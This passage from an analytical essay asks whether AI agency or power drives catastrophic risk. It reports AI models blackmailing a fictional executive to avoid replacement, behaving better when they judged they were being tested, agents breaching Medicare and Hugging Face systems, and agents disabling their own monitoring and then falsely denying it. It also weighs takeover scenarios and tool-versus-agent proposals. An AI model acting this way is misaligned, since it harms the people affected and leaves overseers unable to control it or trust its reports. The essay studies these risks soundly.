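His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values keeping her job at 50, getting away with the money at 100 and getting caught at −100. Her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success by 30, to 70. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth −15 to her on average, compared with 50 for keeping her job, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success rose above about 88%.

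This can happen if she becomes a better hacker or the company's security gets worse, even if her character stays the same. But if her dislike of stealing reduced the value of success by 60, to 40, she would keep her job even if she were certain to get away with it. Thorstad in effect expects advanced AI systems to resemble this second employee.

Carlsmith thinks an AI system's scruples would offer less protection if the system could take over the world easily and in many ways. It would have little reason to fear failure, and it could look for a route that its scruples allowed. He finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could end up in this position, but thinks people may well be able to prevent it. If the system did not have many easy ways to take over, he considers it much less clear that seeking power would be worth it, even for a superintelligent system.

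The two philosophers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think the outcome depends on what a system values overall, and Carlsmith adds that it also depends on the options people leave open. Neither can be inferred from the system's agency alone.

### The blackmail tests

In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. The researchers had each model handle email at a fictional company and usually gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system, and that he was having an affair.

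Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. No one had asked for or suggested blackmail. The executive was fictional, so the threats harmed no one.

These rates do not show how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately made it hard for a model to protect its goal or its position by milder means. They also acknowledged that, because they had placed the important facts close together, a model might have treated the affair as a detail it was supposed to use. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside tests.

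The comparisons between versions are more informative than the rates. When the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict between their goal and the company's plans, they almost never did anything harmful, so the behaviour was a response to the situation, not a random fault. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

Many models also went ahead with blackmail after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical. This makes GPT-4o's answer about cancer less reassuring, because a model can state the moral objection to an action and still carry it out.

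Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is consistent with Carlsmith's earlier concern that systems might behave better when they recognise a test. It does not prove him right, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drove its behaviour.

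### Incidents outside the laboratory

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that, by 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. Most dated from May or June. The total is a poor measure of how common such behaviour is, because it depends on how many tasks the agents carried out, how many incidents people noticed and which ones the company chose to publish.

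In one case in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

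OpenAI's models also breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was more serious than a model misbehaving in a simulated office, because real customers rely on those systems.

To classify a breach, an assessor needs to know what the person in charge asked for. If someone told an agent to break into a particular system, the breach is misuse, and the agent was used as a tool. If someone asked for information and the agent broke in to get it, the agent chose the harmful step itself. In an intermediate case, someone asks an agent to attack a practice target and it goes on to attack a real one. The damage could be the same in all three cases, but a rule against malicious customers would prevent only the first.

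The instructions are clearer in two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October. Agents took routine instructions from people as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

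The immediate harm was that people could see less of what the agents were doing. These cases matter more for risk assessment than that harm suggests. An assessor might have estimated from past equipment breakdowns that the monitoring would fail one day in 100, but that estimate would have left out the possibility that the monitored agent would weaken the monitoring.

### Four explanations

People explain such behaviour in at least four ways, and each explanation implies something different about when it should stop.

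| Explanation | What the system is doing | When the behaviour should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved means | Pursuing a goal that someone gave it, by a method nobody approved | When the goal no longer requires it |
| Role-play | Continuing a story in which a machine would misbehave | When the details no longer suggest such a story |
| Over-persistence | Treating every obstacle as something to get past | When the instructions make clear that it may give up |
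| Goals of its own | Pursuing something beyond the task | Not reliably, since it could appear in unrelated tasks |

The blackmail tests partly support the first explanation, because conflict with an assigned goal was enough to make some models act against the company. But some models also used blackmail after reading in the emails that their replacement would share their goal. A model pursuing only that goal would have had much less reason to resist being replaced. These models might have valued their own survival, or they might have been continuing a familiar story about a machine that does not want to die.

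Over-persistence could explain why OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring, if the monitoring was slowing them down. It explains the false denial less well. An agent might deny something to avoid the consequences, but language models also give inaccurate accounts of their own actions for no apparent purpose, so one false denial is weak evidence of a plan to deceive.

Developers could try to distinguish between these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could keep the incentives but remove the details that resemble fiction, or keep the story but tell the agent that an unfinished task is acceptable. The evidence so far neither requires the fourth explanation nor rules it out.

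Even without the fourth explanation, the systems selected harmful means that nobody had chosen, which is enough to add a scenario to a risk assessment. This claim is more modest than the claim that AI systems want things for themselves, and it is much better supported.

### Extending the plot

Archer and Suhendra (2026) develop the second explanation in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. Ken Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. They deny that either the blackmail test or the Hugging Face breach is evidence of rogue AI.

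Archer and Suhendra think the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to deal with anything the world presents, yet unable to notice that it is carrying out an absurd command. A chess engine doesn't need to judge whether a game is worth winning, because the rules fix its goal and the positions it can meet. In the real world, events keep upsetting people's plans, and people can respond by asking whether a plan made sense in the first place. Archer and Suhendra consider this ability part of general intelligence.

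Language models lack it, in their view. They call the models "plot extenders", which continue the story that the earlier text began. A model can't experience the story as absurd, step out of it and take responsibility for what happens next. Giving it tools or a body would not by itself change this. On this view, a model that appears to have gone rogue has reached the limits of its intelligence rather than turned against anyone.

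The argument depends heavily on what "general intelligence" means. A system might be able to question its goal and keep it anyway, as people sometimes stick with terrible plans after long reflection. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would not make it conclude that it should try to win. If we define general intelligence to include questioning absurd commands, a system without it could still be extremely good at hacking.

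Suppose, though, that Archer and Suhendra are right about today's models. Without tools, a model that extends a story about blackmail can only produce alarming text. If it controls an email account, it can send the threat, and the fact that it was continuing a plot doesn't make the recipient any safer. Archer and Suhendra also say that these systems pose risks, although the title of their essay might reassure people.

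If this account is right, developers could reduce the risk by identifying situations that resemble stories about treacherous machines and avoiding creating them. They would worry less about a model secretly pursuing the same aim through many separate tasks, because each task would begin a new plot. They would also have less reason to trust a model to refuse when a task took a harmful turn, because refusing would require it to stop following the plot.

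The two main criticisms of the rogue-AI argument conflict over whether language models can question a goal or plan. Thorstad is reassured because he thinks they understand moral reasons and can see that a badly worded goal isn't worth pursuing at all costs. Archer and Suhendra think that models cannot really question a plan. Thorstad's argument is less reassuring if they are right, but if models do understand moral reasons, it is harder to attribute the blackmail to an inability to see what was wrong with it.

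The account also does not settle whether a plot extender adapts to defences. If a story is about a resourceful assistant and a safeguard blocks its first attempt, the natural continuation may be that the assistant tries something else. Such a model could count as an agent under the test of whether its behaviour would change if the defence changed, even though it takes no responsibility for anything.

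### How much of the argument has support?

The no-decision claim now has the most support of the four claims that Harari and Carlsmith combine. Models have chosen harmful actions that nobody requested, both in Anthropic's tests and, according to OpenAI, in real use. But people had given these models their tasks and access, so the evidence is much more about models choosing harmful ways to carry out assigned tasks than about models pursuing goals that nobody gave them.

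There is some evidence that AI systems adapt. Agents weakened the OpenAI monitoring that was supposed to constrain them, and Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it said it was in a test than when it did not. Neither case shows how a system would respond to a series of improved defences, which an assessor would need to know to estimate how long a safeguard would last.

These cases provide almost no support for the growth claim. An agent that breaks into a portal gains access it did not have before, but Harari was talking about AI that produces more powerful AI, and Carlsmith about power that accumulates until people can't take it back.

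Refraining from deliberate misuse is evidently not enough, since the interference with OpenAI's monitoring followed routine instructions. But people can still protect themselves by withholding access or switching systems off. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason will weaken as the models improve, even if their propensities stay the same.

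## Is power, rather than agency, what makes a technology dangerous?

METR thought the risk of catastrophe was low mainly because the models couldn't yet do enough damage. This suggests the main objection to the strong thesis, which is that danger depends on power rather than agency. A weak system does little harm even if it has bad propensities, and a warhead can destroy a city without having any. Perhaps assessors should ask how much power a technology gives and who can get it, and treat agency as a detail.

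One way to test the objection is to imagine changing a technology's power or people's access to it while its agency stays the same, then changing its agency while power and access stay the same, and compare how much the risk changes in each case.

### Many weapons or warlike people

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) begins by criticizing scholars for studying dangerous technologies while neglecting the people who might use them. Torres defines a tool as any technology that can serve somebody's purposes, and an agent as any person or machine that can choose what it does. In this account, a tool can cause a catastrophe only in combination with an agent, who either intends the catastrophe ("terror") or makes a mistake ("error").

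Torres imagines two worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, who are compassionate and almost never violent. World Y has only one such technology, but its population is warlike. Torres considers Y clearly more likely to destroy itself, although X would seem more dangerous to someone who counted only the technologies.

This is a good reason to study users as well as tools, but it does little to support the strong thesis, because the agency that makes Y dangerous belongs to its inhabitants and the weapons in both worlds can't act on their own.

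World X may also be less safe than it looks, because peaceable people make mistakes. In Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, a shorter version of the argument, 500 people have a button that would destroy civilisation, and each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

If only 50 people had the button, the chance would be about 39%, and with one person it would be 1%. These cases differ only in the number of people with access, not in anyone's character.

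The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all 500 would press the button only in response to the same false alarm, and that alarm had a 1% chance of occurring per decade, the risk over a decade would be 1% instead of 99%. A shared cause makes disaster less likely here because any one person is enough to bring it about. The effect was the opposite in the earlier example, where one working safeguard out of three could prevent disaster, so a shared fault made it much more likely.

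Torres classes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as an agent, like a terrorist, and objects to other writers treating it as a technological risk. On this view, narrow AI systems are tools, but a system with human-level intelligence makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals. Torres thinks such a system would still pose no direct threat until it gained control of a tool, such as nuclear weapons or an automated biology laboratory, so a direct threat requires both agency and power. Human-level intelligence seems too high a threshold for agency, though, because a much less capable system can find its own way around a safeguard.

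### A bomb that anyone could make

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. They also could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom expects people would have destroyed many cities out of hatred, for revenge or extortion, or just to see what would happen.

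These "easy nukes" have no more agency than a real warhead. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy nuke whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. So wider access alone could greatly increase the risk. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise of the strong thesis, that agency changes the answers more than differences in power, access or institutions do.

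Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

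1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
2. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a world could be vulnerable.

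| Type | Example | How devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Many people can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to |
| 2a | A safe nuclear first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking before a rival does |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Billions of people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons |
| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Everyone means well and overlooks a hidden danger |

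None of the four requires a technology that acts on its own. They differ in how much it would help to change the people, as in Torres's peaceable world. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology of this sort would be. He considers it roughly as likely that one person could use it to kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range spans about four powers of ten, and halving the number of willing people changes it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If there were otherwise enough of them to devastate civilisation anywhere in the range, halving their number would prevent this in about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%, of cases.

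Motives matter much more for a first strike, because only a few states could launch one. Bostrom thinks the possibility of a first strike would be far less alarming if the rival states were on terms as friendly as Finland and Sweden are.

### Safe matches

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute who has worked on quantum computing and neural networks, uses Bostrom's hypothesis to criticise the usual emphasis on rogue AI. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that the fundamental issue is "the power conferred by the machines", whether people or uncontrolled machines use it. He expects superintelligence to speed up science, and thinks a deep enough understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics, for instance, contributed to semiconductors and modern medicine but also to nuclear weapons.

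In his main scenario, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent system for help with starting a pandemic. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. It ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. A carefully trained AI system would refuse to help them. But armies and other organisations may build systems that don't refuse, and users can undo the training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that they could modify an openly available model for a few hundred dollars to make it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

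Nielsen calls a technology that is cheap, easy to use and able to end humanity a "recipe for ruin". His version of the hypothesis is more extreme than Bostrom's, which also covers technologies that are expensive and difficult to use. Nielsen acknowledges that the first superintelligent system would probably cost too much to count as a recipe for ruin, but he expects cheaper ones to follow.

His first complaint about the emphasis on rogue machines is that people who find such machines implausible dismiss the whole danger, including the danger from the cultist, who needs only an obedient machine. This may well be true, but an argument can put sceptics off and still describe a real risk.

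Nielsen also complains that worry about rogue machines draws people into alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. He thinks alignment brings dangerous capabilities closer because it makes AI products more attractive. He still wants people to prevent AI systems from going rogue, but regards this as subsidiary to making the world safe. He compares people who focus too much on it to a swimmer who needs stronger arms to reach the Olympics, then concentrates so much on weightlifting that her swimming suffers.

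*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes loss of control as a special case of too much concentrated destructive power, and compares aligning a powerful AI system to making matches "safe". Societies protect themselves from fire mainly by changing the match's surroundings, through building materials, alarms and fire codes. In 2014, the United States spent about $273 billion on such protection and lost another $55 billion to fires.

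The comparison with fire works for misuse, because a cultist who can't get help from one AI system can try another, just as an arsonist can find another match. But engineers can predict how long a fire door will hold because a fire doesn't search for another door that has been left open, whereas an AI agent might search for gaps in its protections. If so, protections outside the machine have no fixed strength either, and someone who agrees with Nielsen that power is the root problem still has to consider agency when choosing them.

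Readers who commented on Nielsen's essay objected that AI systems might cause human extinction without inventing anything, if people had already put them in charge of robots and infrastructure and the systems together cut off what people need to live. Nielsen could answer that the AI would then be the dangerous technology. But if whatever an agent uses to do harm counts as power, the claim that power is fundamental becomes true by definition. Nielsen doesn't make the claim that would threaten the weak thesis, which is that two equally powerful systems are equally dangerous even if only one of them resists correction.

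One of these readers also suggested aligning an AI system to the principle that it should not develop technologies faster than human institutions can cope with them. That system's propensity would then limit the power available to everyone who relied on it. It would not limit anyone who built a system without the principle, and Nielsen expects that somebody would build one.

### When people supply the planning

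Carlsmith thinks three properties together make an AI system dangerous, but a person could supply two of them, planning and strategic awareness. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything into paperclips, including people. Suppose instead that the system is extremely good at carrying out tasks but can't plan strategically. An ambitious person could write the plan, make the difficult judgements, hide the operation from the authorities and run more copies of the system as the plan succeeded. Everyone else might then lose power as permanently as they would in the paperclip case.

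Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked in a similar way on a much smaller scale. People spent years gathering intelligence and planning the attack, and the program supplied the technical ability. An intelligence agency could direct a far more capable system to break into foreign governments' networks and manipulate what their citizens read, with officials deciding at each stage when to act and when to hide.

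The person and the machine together form an agent with all three of Carlsmith's properties, so this catastrophe does involve agency. This is the same boundary problem that made almost every hazard count as adaptive once its designers were included. But it still matters in practice whether the agency lies in the person or the machine. Police and access controls can stop a person, whereas stopping a machine from developing dangerous aims is a technical problem. A person and a machine also have to exchange instructions, which investigators might notice. And one person has time to direct only so many systems, while autonomous systems have no such limit.

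These differences are good reasons to guard against human-directed disasters separately, but they also weaken the case for ignoring the machine's agency. If a human director makes an operation easier to detect and harder to expand, then an equally capable system that needs no director is more dangerous, which is all the weak thesis amounts to.

The human-directed route might also become possible sooner, if developers built very capable systems before they built ones that could plan. That order matters less now that AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

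### Risks without a culprit

The arguments so far all focus on who or what causes the harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this can be a mistake. People usually divide AI risks into misuse by a malicious person and accidents in which a system behaves in an unintended way. This division directs attention to the last step before the harm, but a longer chain of causes often leads up to that step.

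Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways before the First World War as a historical example. The timetables interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do it quickly and completely. Some historians think this helped to cause the war and widen it, although others disagree. The trains worked as intended, and nobody had to misuse them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

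They apply this to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

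AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war without any AI system choosing a target or malfunctioning. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrast "structure" with "agency", a term they use broadly to cover a careless engineer as well as a malicious user. They ask whether the risk would fall much if one agent behaved differently. If it wouldn't, because others face the same pressures, they recommend changing those pressures through regulation, liability law or international agreements.

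Malice, incompetence and bad incentives often occur together. The Uber crash was both an accident and a product of competition, so an assessor who put it in only one category would miss one of its causes.

Structural pressures can also explain why people give machines agency. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former US defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". Nielsen likewise expects companies to give assistants and trading systems more agency because customers will find them more useful. An autonomous weapon could still outmanoeuvre a safeguard, whatever the reasons for building it.

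Torres has since moved some way towards this view. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) proposes combining the study of people willing to destroy the world with Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom", which concerns who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe. The two groups need not overlap, since a company or government could be largely responsible for a disaster it never wanted.

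In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) emphasise institutions for a different reason. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a better way to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as a separate and highly autonomous species in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

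However, institutions may slow the benefits of AI more than its harms. A company needs approval before it can sell a drug, but the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare portal acted without anyone's permission. Slow adoption would still limit how many agents were running and what they controlled.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on aligning models and restricting access to them. They consider resilience the most neglected defence. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer whether a criminal, an AI agent or a power cut disables its computers, and it doesn't need to know in advance which to expect. This is probably the best practical argument for paying less attention to agency. It is incomplete, because a criminal or an AI agent, unlike a power cut, might deliberately disable the backups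 first.

### Two routes to the same disaster

The choice between reducing a technology's power and removing its agency depends partly on how much each would lower the total risk. Suppose a technology could cause a catastrophe in any given year either through misuse or by acting autonomously. Removing its agency, perhaps by building AI without goals, would leave the misuse risk unchanged. Suppose also that reducing its power, or the number of people with access to it, would halve both risks.

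| Yearly risk | When misuse is the larger risk | When autonomous action is the larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1% | 0.2% |
| Autonomous action | 0.5% | 2% |
| Total | About 1.5% | About 2.2% |
| Total after removing agency | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total after halving both risks | About 0.75% | About 1.1% |

The totals are slightly below the sums because both catastrophes could happen in the same year. In the first case, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.995, or 1.495%.

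Halving both risks by limiting power is better in the first case, and removing agency is much better in the second, although agency means the same thing in both. Removing agency is better than halving both risks whenever the autonomous risk is larger than the misuse risk. This threshold depends on how much the limit on power reduces the risks. If it cut both by a fifth, removing agency would be better whenever the autonomous risk was more than a quarter of the misuse risk. If it cut both by four fifths, the autonomous risk would have to be more than four times the misuse risk.

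Nielsen and Carlsmith could therefore agree on every step of this calculation and still recommend different policies. Nobody has measured the inputs. Past attacks offer some evidence about misuse, although few attackers have even tried to cause a global catastrophe. There is no record of catastrophic autonomous action.

The table also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. Carlsmith worries that people could not recover from a loss of control. If an autonomous catastrophe were counted as three times as bad as one from misuse, removing agency would be better even in the first case, because it would leave an expected loss of 1 unit, against 1.25 for halving both risks. But a dictator who used AI to take over the world might also be impossible to remove.

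### Are the two risks independent?

The table rests on the assumption that removing the machine's agency does not affect misuse. Nielsen doubts that agency and misuse are so separate, and argues that how people approach one strongly affects the other.

Some catastrophes would involve both misuse and autonomous action. Torres notes that programmers could deliberately make a superintelligent system hostile. Suppose that in the first case every autonomous catastrophe would begin with someone releasing such a system on purpose, and that the 1% risk of misuse already includes these events. The total risk is then 1%, not 1.5%. If the people responsible had no other way to cause a catastrophe, removing agency would reduce the total to 0.5%, as would halving both risks.

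AI agents can also make ordinary misuse easier. A criminal who can leave agents to work unsupervised needs fewer skilled accomplices and can run more operations at once, so removing agency would prevent some misuse as well. In the first case, if more than a quarter of the misuse risk depended on agents in this way, removing agency would leave a risk of less than 0.75% and become a better remedy than limiting AI's power.

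Alignment could instead increase the risk of misuse if it speeds up development. Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made ChatGPT much politer than earlier chatbots, and he thinks ChatGPT's success helped start a race towards superintelligence. If alignment work cut the autonomous risk by 90%, the total risk in the first case would still rise if the work also raised the misuse risk from 1% to more than about 1.45%. In the second case, the misuse risk would have to rise tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, to cancel out the benefit.

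It is hard to know how much alignment has sped companies up, because nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without it. Alignment also includes training models to refuse dangerous requests, which reduces misuse as long as the training keeps working. Overall, alignment could either increase or decrease misuse.

Measures against misuse can make autonomous action by AI more dangerous. Bostrom describes an extreme surveillance system for a world in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers would review anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world economic output. It might stop almost anyone from building a bomb at home, but it would also let AI watch everyone on Earth, including the people responsible for controlling it.

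## Would powerful AI without goals of its own be safer?

If the risk depends mainly on agency, the obvious remedy is to build AI that is just as capable but has no goals. People have proposed several ways to do this since 2012, and an example helps to compare them. Suppose an epidemic is spreading and a health minister asks a very capable AI system how to end it. An AI agent would make a plan and carry it out, perhaps by ordering supplies, emailing laboratories and hiring people to trace contacts. A system without goals would have to help in some other way.

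### Showing the plan instead of carrying it out

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was helping to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator. People had repeatedly asked it to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to make sure advanced AI had the right goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend the institute. One of his objections was that the institute seemed to have neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

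Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought a tool and an agent could share the same first step, working out which action would best achieve some result given the available data. An agent then takes that action, whereas a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. He saw no reason to expect a program that only displays its calculations to deliberately trick its user.

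With such a tool, the minister would see a list of plans, and nothing would happen until she chose one. If the tool misinterpreted her question and put "kill everyone who is infected" at the top, she would reject the plan and rephrase the question. An agent that made the same mistake might start carrying out the plan before she could reject it.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would probably ignore theories about safe goals too, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

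### Plans that nobody can check

The minister can reject a bad plan only if she recognises it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that even a superintelligent tool's plan that would kill everyone would consist of steps such as funding a laboratory, emailing a politician and running some code. The minister would have to rely on the tool's summary of where those steps led. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise was "nearly the entirety of the problem". If programmers defined a good summary as one people would later agree was good, a plan that ended with the AI altering people's minds until they agreed would score very well.

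Armstrong found one real advantage of a tool AI over an agent. Humans carrying out a plan to kill people one by one would stop after the first few deaths, so a tool looking for plans that work would not propose it. But for the same reason, the tool would be more likely to propose plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

Readers who commented on Armstrong's essay noticed that this depends on how the tool scores its plans. In an invented example, one plan would prevent 90% of the deaths, but an honest description of its costs gives it only a 30% chance of being acceptable to the minister. Another would prevent 60%, and a reassuring description gives it an 80% chance. If the tool scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, the first scores higher. If it scores each plan by what would happen if it displayed the plan, the second scores higher because of its description,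 with an expected 48% of deaths prevented against 27%. Karnofsky's tool scores actions rather than displays, which avoids the worst of this problem. But whether a plan can end an epidemic depends partly on whether the public will cooperate, so it is hard to keep persuasiveness out of the score entirely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that "just make suggestions" is simple to say in English but hard to program, because the tool must understand what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, search an enormous number of plans and explain the result. He also argued that if the tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people might be unable to confirm even that the sequence would produce that protein.

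Having an AI display its plans instead of executing them is a better safeguard when the plans are easier to check. It works well for the Rubik's Cube, an example Yudkowsky mentions, which took researchers decades to solve in at most 20 moves from any position, though anyone can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube. It is a reasonable safeguard for a vaccine, which is harder to check but can be tested in a clinical trial. It is a weak one for a year-long programme to change how millions of people behave, because such a plan is almost impossible to check before it is carried out.

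### Why people turn tools into agents

Even a good safeguard, such as requiring a human to approve each step, helps only while people use it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that people won't use this one for long, because the human becomes the slowest part of the process. If analysis and approval each take half the time, even instantaneous analysis can only double the overall speed.

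The minister would feel this pressure for humane reasons. If cases double every three days and her officials take a day to approve each recommendation, there will be about 26% more cases by the time anyone acts. She might sensibly let the system issue test kits and quarantine notices itself, then give it more authority as it proved reliable. Armstrong later suggested, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), that the tool might even recommend this, because the best plan makes good use of the available resources and the AI is one of the minister's best.

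People may also become worse at checking. Gwern describes a form of chess in which humans play with computer help. At first the humans improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

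Second, Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained.

This argument is weaker as a case against tools. Gwern counts many things as agency, including a program's choice of which part of an image to examine closely. Such choices may make a program cleverer, but they give it no reason to resist being switched off. AlphaGo could also lose millions of games in training without hurting anyone, but no system can practise that way on real epidemics. Developers might be able to do most of the training on fixed data and add only a thin layer of software that acts.

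### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, whose gray goo scenario had alarmed Joy, was more optimistic about limited systems. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposed many AI services with bounded tasks instead of one agent that does everything. In Gwern's summary, Drexler argues that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically despite the benefits of agency.

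In the epidemic, one service might forecast the spread, another might design vaccines and a third might schedule deliveries. The ministry would combine their work. Some services could act, such as by dispatching lorries, but none would have the job of ending the epidemic by whatever means worked. The remaining dangers would come mostly from combining the services' work. For example, the forecast might be based on vaccines going to the worst-affected districts while the scheduler sent them to the districts that were easiest to reach.

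Someone could also connect the services into a single agent, and Drexler didn't deny this. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated". It adds that people who can build reliable tools could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents.

### What companies chose to sell

Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because nearly all software could run as a tool and usually did. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without a person's approval, but people notice only the software they interact with. For example, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell shares within microseconds.

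For a while chatbots fitted Karnofsky's picture quite well, since they answered questions and left the user to act. But in February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reported that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks. Companies released agents widely in 2025 and 2026. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says agents make business sense because users want them. Companies kept selling them in 2026 despite incidents such as the Medicare breach.

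Gwern was right that people would want agents. Karnofsky was partly right about the technology, because a single model can answer questions in a chat window or carry out tasks as an agent, depending on the software around it. But he wrongly expected people to leave it in the safer mode. Drexler's forecast has also held up poorly, since companies have put so much effort into general-purpose agents, although they can still divide a job among several agents with narrow roles.

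This affects the value of building better tools, though it doesn't show that tools are unsafe. A very good planner that never acts could become a very good agent as soon as someone connects it to the right software. *LLMs as a planning overhang* makes this point and considers the uncomfortable response of developing agents sooner, while the planners they could use are still weak.

### Scientist AI

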